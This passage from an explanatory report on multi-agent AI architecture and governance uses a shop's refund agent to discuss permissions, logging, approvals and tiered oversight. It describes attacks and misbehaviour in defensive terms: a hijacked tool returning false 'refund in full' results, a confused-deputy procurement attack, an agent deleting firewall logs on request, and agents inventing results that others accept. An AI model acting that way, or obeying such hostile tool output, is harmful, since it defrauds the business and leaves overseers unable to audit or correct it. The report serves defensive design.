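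The paper cites one such team and does not report how common the problem is. Both models take in text and produce text, so the new one fits the interface. But if the old model always asked which kettle the customer meant and the new one guesses, the refund agent breaks because the interface never required the model to ask. Further training on a company's own data makes the problem worse, because the company has to repeat the training when the underlying model changes. The interviewed teams gave this as one reason to prefer prompts.

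A company can reduce its dependence on the model's behaviour by writing down the behaviour it relies on, as tests or code. For example, if a customer who bought two kettles requests a refund for one, the refund tool can list both and require a choice. It then matters less whether the model would have asked which one the customer meant.

Pan and colleagues also found that 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had built their own agent software with direct calls to a model, while the other three used an outside framework. Two teams had started with frameworks such as CrewAI and switched to their own code for production. The teams wanted software that fitted their internal systems and found the basic loop simple enough to write themselves. Some also had security policies that banned certain outside libraries.

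The teams rejected frameworks, which are collections of ready-made parts, but they may still have divided their own software into parts that are easy to replace. Their choice is therefore not necessarily evidence against composability. The finding also may not apply to smaller companies, since the interviews began with large technology companies that have plenty of engineers. In the wider survey, 61 per cent of deployed systems used a framework.

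The third claim, about permissions, has the firmest basis because it depends on access controls rather than on how a model behaves. If one agent can only read orders and a separate component makes payments, an attacker who deceives the first agent with a hostile message can't use that agent's access to move money. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six national cyber agencies, recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", strict controls on handoffs between agents, and expiry dates for delegated powers.

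One of its scenarios shows how the separation can fail to contain an attack. An organisation adds an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and uses the stored permissions to reach account functions. Because the organisation has not isolated its agents from one another, the attacker then reaches the billing and refund agents too.

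### Two safe agents and a leak

Suppose the shop has two agents that would each pass a security review. A case agent reads customers' orders, addresses and complaints but cannot send anything outside the company. A publicity agent answers reviews on a public website but cannot open customer records.

An employee notices that the publicity agent's replies are vague, so she lets it put questions to the case agent. Then:

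1. A stranger posts a review asking where the shop sent order 4417, which never arrived.
2. The publicity agent passes the question to the case agent.
3. The case agent looks up the order and replies with the customer's address.
4. The publicity agent posts the address.

Neither agent exceeded its own permissions. The problem arose from combining the case agent's access to addresses with the publicity agent's ability to publish, so testing each agent alone would probably have missed it.

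Private data can reach the public if a chain of connections leads from the records to the website, and the employee completed such a chain. *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way connections between them, so a company that has approved ten agents individually may still have up to 90 connections to consider. It also has to consider longer chains, since the data could pass through a third agent that neither reads records nor posts anything.

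*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) states the general point: accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checks on components cannot replace checks on the whole system. Mannix proposes to automate part of that work with "agentic linters". A linter is a program that looks for faults in code before it runs. His version would read the declared inputs, outputs and data labels of all tools and agents, then flag:

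- tools that accept sensitive data and post externally;
- unsafe combinations of user-generated content and privileged tools;
- destructive actions that lack an approval step;
- agents that claim to involve a person but do not enforce it.

Such a linter could have warned the employee before she connected the two agents, but it depends on accurate labels and can report only that a path exists. Most answers from the case agent would be harmless, so a shop that blocked the connection would prevent the leak but also lose the better replies. A system that tracks the source of each piece of data while the agents run, as FORGE does, can be more selective.

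The shop could also narrow the interface so that the case agent can return only "delivered", "delayed", "returned" or "refunded", and so cannot pass on an address. A stranger who guesses an order number could still learn whether somebody got a refund, so the shop might prefer to have the publicity agent invite customers to write privately. The two agents were safer than one agent with both sets of tools only while they could not exchange free text.

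### How one failure spreads

The six agencies also describe a failure that begins without an attacker. CISA (2026), the United States cyber-security agency and one of the six, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026. In the scenario, agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out actions depend closely on each other and delegate work without strong checks. A small fault then spreads in stages:

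| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| A fault in the coordination makes agents replan repeatedly and hand over vague subtasks | A shared limit on steps and delegation |
| Tool calls and messages multiply until parts of the system fail | A default that stops the work and alerts staff |
| Agents invent results, and other agents accept them as true | A comparison with the original source at each handoff |
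| An agent selects a malicious or badly configured outside tool | A list of approved tools |
| The tool sends back harmful instructions, which compromise a second agent | Isolation between agents |
| False information spreads, and agents open confidential documents | A permission check on every request |

Most of these measures are among the agencies' recommendations, but the agencies do not match them to stages in this way. They also do not say that such a cascade has happened or how likely it is. The second half of the cascade requires a bad tool to be available at the wrong moment. This is somewhat more plausible because, according to the guidance, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

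The third stage, where one agent trusts something another made up, has occurred in experiments. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability because the later stages never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, agents criticised each other's views until the group abandoned a minority view that was correct. More discussion between agents therefore can't reliably replace checking against the facts.

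*Maat* (2026) places fixed checks in code at each handoff to confirm that required fields are present and that names and other details stay consistent from one agent to the next. In the shop, these checks would catch an agent that changed the order number halfway through a case, but not one that invented a delivery date and repeated it consistently.

### Comparing one agent with several

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), is the best-known catalogue of failures in agent teams. It sorts 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*. The three main groups are poor system design, such as an unclear role; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent reported; and missing or faulty verification. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as 42,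 37 and 21 per cent, but those figures come from an earlier version with just over 200 records, and *Maat* notes that they have since changed.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that better models alone will not remove all of these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. That may be right, but a catalogue of team failures can't show that using a team caused them, because a single agent can also misread its instructions or skip a check. Testing this requires giving the same task to one agent and to several.

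Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this on six benchmarks, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** agents debate with each other until they agree.
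- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, and agents can also talk among themselves.

All of them had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so a single agent had more rounds to work with than each member of a team. Average success rates varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | +57% |
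| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | −15% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | −70% |

Averaged across all the tests, teams of agents did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but this average is of little use for choosing a design for a particular job. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and design, so small differences in those results mean little.

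Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. In the finance tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same material in sequence and covered less of it. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. The multi-agent team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

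Coordination added many turns in every case. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Under a fixed budget, each message between agents leaves less for the task.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of failed tasks. Based on average success rates, independent teams failed about 18 per cent more often than single agents (63.0 against 53.4 per cent), and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Independent teams might have done better with a final step that compared their answers, as in Anthropic's voting pattern.

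The study suggests, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests. It did not hold for the office tasks, where single agents were well above 45 per cent but decentralised teams still did slightly better.

The statistics behind the rule are also weak. The threshold comes from dividing two estimated coefficients, 0.040 and 0.236, and the first could easily be zero. The second is the evidence that extra agents help less where one agent is already strong, but it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient that most clearly remains significant after this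 adjustment shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well.

### What a handoff loses

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect teams to lose. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the message that one agent in a team writes from *C* for the next. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, then says

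*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any. If the agent that reads the kettle case omits the replacement from its summary, the agent that decides on the refund has no way to know about it.

The argument assumes that the single agent uses all the information in its context. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the material first may do better, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The argument also assumes that the next agent sees only the message. In the finance tasks, agents ran their own searches and could find facts that no other agent had sent them, so the inequality does not rule out the gains on those tasks.

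Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require linking several facts, without tools. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0 per cent correct across four models and two sets of questions, while teams that debated averaged 38.0 per cent and teams that worked in sequence averaged 37.6 per cent. With 100 tokens the teams did better, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither single agents nor teams had enough tokens for useful reasoning.

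Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, scoring 60.0 per cent alone and 66.0 per cent in a sequential or debating team on one set of questions with a budget of 500 tokens. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to Gemini often shows much less reasoning than its budget allows, while several calls show more in total. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from extra thinking. The same could be true of the advantage multi-agent systems showed in Anthropic's internal research, since Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that agents consume 15 times more tokens. A company that only wants better answers could first try giving the extra tokens to one agent.

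*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, but each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Splitting a fixed amount of work among more agents reduces the tokens each one uses, and beyond about eight agents the extra tokens needed for coordination outweighed that reduction. This result doesn't show that teams of eight build the best software.

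### When to split

The evidence supports using several agents when a job divides into largely independent parts, particularly when each part requires its own search, and a single agent when each step depends on the last. Most refunds involve dependent steps. The right amount depends on the order, then on the shipment, then on whether a replacement is on its way, and an agent that sees all three is less likely to pay twice.

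deVadoss would begin with one supervised agent and split it only for a lasting reason, such as different owners, different access to tools or data, separate tests or separate release schedules. His own evaluation on 10,000 business tasks gave a single agent 45.2 per cent "safe success", an uncontrolled swarm of small agents 23.1 per cent and his proposed design 70.6 per cent. He chose the competing designs and described one of them as "design-poor", so the size of his design's lead deserves some caution. The poor result for the swarm is easier to believe, because it fits what Kim and colleagues found for teams without coordination.

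One agent would probably investigate a case more accurately than two, but the shop has a good security reason to keep payment credentials away from the agent that reads customers' messages. It can let one agent handle the whole investigation and give the payment credentials to a tool that issues refunds. The tool looks up the order, checks for a replacement and applies the refund rules in code, so it doesn't depend on the agent's summary.

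deVadoss argues that adding a second agent to review the first is justified only if the reviewer has separate evidence, a separate test or a specific policy to enforce. A reviewer that reads only the first agent's account of the kettle will probably agree with it, while one that also checks the shipping record may find the replacement.

The shop might use several agents for its yearly review of refunds. One could study breakages by courier, another could study faults by supplier, and a third could look for repeat claims by the same customers. An orchestrator could then combine their results for the manager. The three agents can work at the same time, and no agent needs the ability to make payments. The third would still handle personal data, so its report should contain only totals, with no names, by the time it reaches an agent that can publish anything.

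## How governance requirements shape architecture

The shop controls which part of its system can move money by keeping the payment credentials in a separate tool. It also needs governance rules that establish who decides that the agent may refund up to 100 dollars, who answers to a customer the agent wrongly turned away, who can switch the agent off on a Sunday, and what the system should record.

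Governance differs from security, which protects a system from people who try to misuse it, and from model behaviour, which is what the model tends to do with a given input. Even if no attacker has ever fooled the refund agent and the model follows the refund policy exactly, the shop has a governance problem if the policy refuses all claims after 14 days and nobody can find out who added that rule. With good governance, the agent can still pay for the wrong kettle, but the shop can find out why, tell the customer who will put it right, and stop the agent from doing it again.

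### What the rules say and whom they bind

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, sorts the risks of agents into five classes:

- **Privilege:** the agent can reach more than its job requires, such as every customer's orders.
- **Design and configuration:** builders set the system up badly, for example by checking permissions only when it starts.
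- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as refunding every complaint to keep customers happy.
- **Structural:** a fault in one part spreads through its connections to other parts.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which part of the system caused an action.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A refund agent that reads home addresses and pays out money arguably does not qualify. But the same document explains how to handle high-impact actions and privileged credentials, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk work. It also recommends increasing an agent's independence gradually, so a company can reasonably treat low-risk work as the place to start. The agencies also ask organisations to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to an agent.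 For example, the shop might replace any cracked item under 20 dollars without an investigation.

Singapore's IMDA framework has four dimensions: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. The last covers the shop's customers as well as its staff. A customer should learn at the start of the conversation that she is dealing with an agent, what it can decide, and which person she can contact if she disagrees.

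The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for recruitment and credit scoring but not ordinary retail refunds. Such a system must record events automatically throughout its life, and people must be able to oversee it, override its output and stop it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

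The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, already expects senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of the AI in their part of the business, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports. The FCA can enforce its rules by fining firms, banning individuals and prosecuting. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that a firm must show it understands how much autonomy its systems have and how it controls them under stress. The firm remains responsible even if a supplier built the agent.

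These duties come mostly from older law, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The FCA told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that it was not currently asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

| Source | Date | Legal force | Does it bind the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cyber agencies | May 2026 | Advice | No |
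| IMDA | Version 1.5, May 2026 | Voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Law | Probably not, unless it also uses an agent for something like recruitment |
| FCA | 24 November 2026 | Guidance on binding rules | Only if it carries on a regulated activity |

If its agent began offering customers credit to pay in instalments, the shop could unintentionally come under the FCA's rules and might need authorisation as a credit broker. Even if it stays outside all four sets of rules, consumer and data-protection law still applies to its refunds, whether a person or an agent decides them.

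### From requirement to component

None of these documents contains a design for a refund agent, but together they imply much of one.

**Accountability requires separate agent identities.** To hold someone responsible for a refund, the shop must know which agent paid it. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Other systems then refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register. IMDA adds that the identity should be traceable to a responsible person or department, and that the records should show in what capacity the agent acted.

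When an agent issues a refund, it acts on a customer's request but uses the shop's authority, because customers can't authorise their own refunds. The record should therefore name the customer as the person who asked and the head of customer service as the person whose authority the agent used. IMDA concedes that current identity systems, which assume one individual per account, work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions. Customers may also send their own agents, and the FCA expects financial firms to work out how to recognise these agents and establish what their owners have consented to.

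Giving an agent an identity doesn't make it accountable, however. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for the financial system, suggested that firms could adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The final version, in October, dropped the idea. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB now stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

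The shop therefore needs named people as well as named agents. According to IMDA, the specialists who approve the agents' draft reports at PwC Singapore share responsibility with three other parties. An owner is responsible for whether the agent suits the task, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers maintain the prompts and watch for changes in the model. In a small shop one person may do several of these jobs, but someone must still be able to answer the questions that each job covers.

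**Audit calls for a complete record of actions.** Engineers can often investigate ordinary software by running it again with the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may act differently even when the prompt appears identical, so the shop has to record what happened at the time. For each refund, the record would need to include:

- the agent's identity and the versions of its model, prompt and refund policy;
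- the customer's request, and the order data as the agent saw it;
- every tool call and the result of each permission check, including calls that the software blocked;
- the name of anyone who approved the refund, and what the approval screen showed;
- the payment reference.

The FCA wants firms' incident reports to cover significant near misses as well as failures, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If the payment tool blocked the agent from refunding 900 dollars for a kettle, a log of completed payments would not include the attempt.

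The agent must not be able to edit this record. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to change files throughout the system. In the shop, the harness should write the log, and the agent should have no tool that alters it. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

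If the shop logs every step of 500 cases a day, at, say, 12 steps per case, it would collect 6,000 entries a day and more than two million a year. The agencies warn that such logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to find. Putting a case number on every entry, as in the Bounded Autonomy Layer, lets an investigator retrieve the full record of a refund with one search. If several agents work on a case, they should all use the same number. Otherwise an investigator may find that each agent kept within its narrow task and still be unable to tell which one caused the error.

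**Oversight calls for a state in which work can pause.** Suppose staff must approve refunds above 100 dollars, and the agent proposes one of 150:

1. The payment tool recognises that the amount is over the limit and does not pay.
2. The system saves the proposal, the evidence and the version numbers, and marks the case as waiting for approval.
3. A member of staff approves that amount for that item.
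4. The tool checks the order again, in case a colleague has refunded the item in the meantime.
5. The tool pays, using a reference that prevents a second payment on the same approval.

The saved state makes the approval meaningful. If a restart erased the case, the agent would have to investigate again and might reach a different conclusion, so it could carry out a different proposal from the one staff approved. In Pan and Hou's system for retail chains, the waiting state survives a restart, and the software gateway blocks duplicate actions. The six agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

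**Change control calls for versioned prompts and policies.** An employee who changes "refund damaged items" to "resolve complaints quickly" in the prompt of a shop's refund agent has changed the shop's refund policy, perhaps without realising it. If the shop numbers each version of the prompt and stores that number with every refund, it can later list the refunds made under the new wording and restore the old one. Changes are still worth testing beforehand, because restoring the prompt doesn't recover money already refunded.

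IMDA lists four kinds of event that should start a review: technical changes such as a new model, changes in the business, a drop in performance, and new legal requirements. It would let minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, get a lighter review. The shop should be careful with that category, because a small edit may have a large effect. Kanchi's experiments showed that the wording of an agent's options can determine whether it interferes with another agent. Running the new version on the stored cases that the shop would use to check a new model is a better test than the size of the edit.

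**Stopping an agent requires revocable credentials.** Closing the program that runs the model may not stop refunds already queued or helpers the agent has started. Revoking the credential that authorises payments does stop them, if the payment service checks the credential each time. An agent that handles 500 cases in an eight-hour day handles about one a minute. If each credential stays valid for 15 minutes, the agent could pay about 15 more refunds after someone decides to stop it. If the service checks a central register before each payment, the first payment attempted after the credential is revoked fails.

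The credential must also belong to this agent alone. If the refund agent shares a key with the software that pays suppliers, revoking the key stops both, and staff will hesitate to revoke it when they are unsure whether anything is wrong. The shop also needs a queue that sends customers' complaints to staff while the agent is off.

Several of these components depend on the same decision, made just before an action. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose to make it in one place, outside the agent, with a rule of the form

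Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ)

*q* is the request, Π is the set of policies, *d* is the decision and Γ is the list of obligations that come with it. For the 150-dollar refund, *d* might be "allow" and Γ might be "get approval first, hide the address in the log, and tell the customer when to expect the money". If a permission system returns only yes or no, the programmer of each tool has to remember these obligations. The drawback of a central component is that a wrong rule in it affects every agent at once, and if it fails, all refunds stop.

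### How an attack can pass an audit

The six agencies use a hypothetical procurement agent to show what happens when identity and permission controls are weak. A company lets the agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains access to everything the agent can reach.

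This is a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to act for them. The agencies say the audit logs look legitimate because every action appears under a trusted agent's identity. The middle and right-hand columns below show what an auditor would probably find at each stage and what would have helped.

| What happens | What the log shows | What would have exposed it |
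|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps broad access long after deployment | A valid grant of access | A regular comparison of its permissions with its work |
| Other agents come to trust its output | Messages between known agents | A check of each request, whoever sends it |
| The attacker takes over the minor tool | Ordinary tool calls | A separate identity for the tool, with few permissions |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Approvals by the procurement agent | A record of what led to each approval |

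Each entry in this log is accurate but misleading, because the log records the agent's and the attacker's actions under the same name. The agencies also warn about secret keys shared by several agents. When agents share a key, the log can't show which of them acted.

Checking permissions before every action is necessary, but it wouldn't have been enough here, because if approving payments is part of the agent's job, a fraudulent approval passes the same check as an honest one. The company also has to record where each instruction came from and limit what the agent may approve, for example to existing suppliers and agreed amounts.

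The same could happen to the refund agent through its parcel-tracking tool. An attacker who controls the tool could return the message "parcel destroyed in transit, refund in full" for any order. The log would show that the agent paid 90 dollars under a valid policy. If the log also recorded that the only evidence was a tracking result, an auditor could search for other refunds that relied on the same tool and find the pattern.

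### Requirements that conflict

A complete log conflicts with data minimisation, the principle in European data-protection law that organisations should hold only the personal data they need. The agencies recommend monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory and the agent's reasoning. When an agent handles a refund, the resulting records may include the customer's address, a photograph of her kitchen and her explanation that she missed the deadline because she was in hospital. IMDA recommends making the records of problematic runs impossible to delete, but warns that multi-agent systems may log sensitive data by accident.

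The shop can't leave the choice to the model. In tests Google ran with the Singapore government, an agent helping people apply for social assistance had to leave out personal details the application didn't need. In a significant number of cases it included them, sometimes because it assumed it should pass on everything it had received.

Terminal 3's payroll agent suggests a better approach. It works only with reference numbers, so the company can permanently record all of its steps, including blocked ones, without copying salaries or bank details into the log. The shop could do something similar for structured data by logging the order number, the amount and the fact that a replacement had shipped, while keeping the address in the customer database.

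Customers' messages are harder to handle because they may contain the reason for a refund. The shop could store each message separately, encrypted with its own key, and put only a pointer in the log. Destroying the key later makes the message unreadable but leaves the log intact. If the customer then disputes the decision, though, the shop can prove what the agent did but not what it was responding to. No design removes this conflict entirely, so someone has to decide how long a dispute remains likely and set the deletion date accordingly.

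Stopping an agent quickly can conflict with treating customers fairly. If the shop revokes the agent's credential after the agent has promised a refund but before it has issued it, the customer doesn't get the money. Staff can also use the saved case state to list the cases that were under way and finish them by hand.

Strict change control can also delay an urgent repair. If the agent starts refunding lost parcels twice, a full review of the corrected prompt might take too long. It makes sense to let the person on duty reduce the agent's authority immediately and require a review only before anyone restores or widens it.

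### Whether governance drives architecture

Raghav and colleagues at SuperAgentX AI argue that companies should treat AI governance as a problem of system architecture and not only of model safety. The components above support the claim that governance can determine a design. Whether it usually does depends on builders' intentions, and the Berkeley survey of deployed agents suggests that it does not.

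Pan and colleagues asked builders to rank five categories of challenge. Of the 29 people with deployed systems who answered, 11 (38 per cent) ranked "core technical performance" first, five (17 per cent) chose "compliance and user trust" and one (3 per cent) chose "transparency and governance". With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anything up to about 18 per cent for governance, and from about 21 to 58 per cent for technical performance. The gap between these two is still unlikely to be due to chance.

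The categories don't match governance as this section defines it. "Transparency and governance" covers explanations, bias and legal responsibility. Tracking versions so that auditors can check them falls under "data and model integrity", and security falls under "system integration and validation". Those two categories account for the remaining 12 people. "Core technical performance" is also broad, covering speed, scale and computing resource use as well as reliability.

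The question was also about difficulty, and a requirement can determine a design without being hard to meet. For example, if a company forbids an agent to change records, its builders can leave out the tools for changing them. Pan and colleagues caution that a low rank means only that builders gave a challenge lower priority than the others, not that they have solved it or think it unimportant.

Reliability also explains many of these designs, and most of the interviewed teams gave it as their reason. Short runs, fixed stages and human checks all make errors rarer or easier to catch. Engineers and auditors both use logs, so the presence of a log doesn't show why a team built it.

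If a refund agent never made a mistake, the shop could drop the fixed stages, the repeated checks and most of the approvals. It would still need to show who had authorised each payment, which policy applied at the time and who could stop the agent if the policy changed. This suggests that most limits on how an agent works exist for reliability, while separate identities, named owners, protected logs and version records exist for governance.

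At some companies, governance requirements determine the design. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data with an outside provider. For five of the 20 teams, connecting to older systems with their own security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, grades its agents by level of agency and is building a software layer to enforce its policies on them. It won't enable the higher levels until that layer is in place.

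The FCA reviewed how firms use AI and found that some had added governance only after deployment and that many were still investing too little in it, according to The Paypers. These findings come from the regulator's contact with firms rather than a count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the FCA calls its examples illustrative and doesn't prescribe a single approach.

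The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that completed it in full, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, Legal 500 reports. A bank might keep people in charge because the law holds its managers responsible or because it doesn't yet trust the agent, and the survey fits either explanation. The Berkeley answers date from 2025, before the 2026 guidance, and builders who have since read the FCA's warning may rank compliance higher.

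### Controls that grow with risk

MSD's levels are an example of tiered governance, in which riskier uses get stricter controls. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the top go to the company's architecture team. The FSB's final recommendations follow the same principle. InfoCom reports that they tie the intensity of human oversight to how important and risky a use is, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. Under the recommendations, firms should also define the conditions that trigger a request for approval.

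The six agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action of moderate importance, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents that share a model is a weak safeguard, for the same reason that voting among calls to one model is weak.

A tiered system depends on sorting requests well. Dayos set the tiers for its IT support agent by scoring each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It put access requests in the lowest tier because it considered them fully reversible, and a person audits a sample every two weeks. But if the agent gives an impostor access to an account, withdrawing that access doesn't recover files the impostor has already copied. A company setting tiers should therefore ask whether the consequences of an action can be reversed,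 as well as the action itself.

Pan and Hou provide the most detailed figures on whether tiers work. They compared their tiered system with several alternatives on 537 tasks from four weeks of real use of their platform. The "critic" in the table is the model that reviews a plan before the software carries it out.

| System | Tasks completed | Risky operations without review | Average time | Average cost |
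|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no governance | 62.4% | 12.8% | 18.5 s | $0.042 |
| Tiers without the critic | 79.3% | 6.3% | 20.8 s | $0.039 |
| Full checks on every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | 42.1 s | $0.098 |
| Tiers | 88.9% | 0.5% | 22.4 s | $0.041 |

The column on risky operations counts those that went ahead without review, not the harm they caused. Adding a reviewer therefore lowers the count almost by definition, even if the reviewer approves everything. Pan and Hou interpret the 12.8 per cent as one in eight high-risk operations. But an agent with no reviewer should leave all of its high-risk operations unreviewed, so the figure makes more sense as a share of all tasks. On that reading, the difference between tiers and full checks is less than one task out of 537.

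The completion rates are better evidence, because adding governance doesn't by definition raise them. The gap between 62.4 and 88.9 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. Much of it may come from catching and repairing errors, which would again make reliability the main benefit of a design presented as governance. Pan and Hou attribute the slightly lower rate with full checks to timeouts and unnecessary interruptions. They don't explain how they judged success, or why a system that makes extra model calls costs no more than a single agent. They had not yet done their planned three-month follow-up when they published.

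The results by tier show that this approach is weakest in the light tier, which should contain only simple, low-risk work. In that tier, 1.2 per cent of cases involved an unreviewed risky operation, compared with 0.3 per cent in the standard tier and none in the full tier. A model assigns the tiers, and about 3.4 per cent of tasks start in the wrong one. Moving a task to a higher tier later helps only if something reveals the risk.

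The critic also wrongly objects in 5 to 8 per cent of cases. To reduce the nuisance, the system turns an objection into a warning when the critic reports low confidence, and lets trusted users override objections with one click. These measures make part of the review less strict than "separation of powers", Pan and Hou's term for their design, suggests.

The shop can avoid some of these problems because refunds are easier to sort than the varied work of a chain of shops. Ordinary code can assign the tier from the amount, the customer's earlier refunds and any replacement on the order, so neither the agent nor a persuasive message can influence it. The shop should still check a sample of the lowest tier. If 55 per cent of its 500 daily cases were in that tier and 1.2 per cent of those needed review, the shop would miss about three a day. An employee who checked 20 of the tier's cases at random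 each day would find a missed case about every four days, soon enough to correct the sorting rule but too late to help the first few customers.
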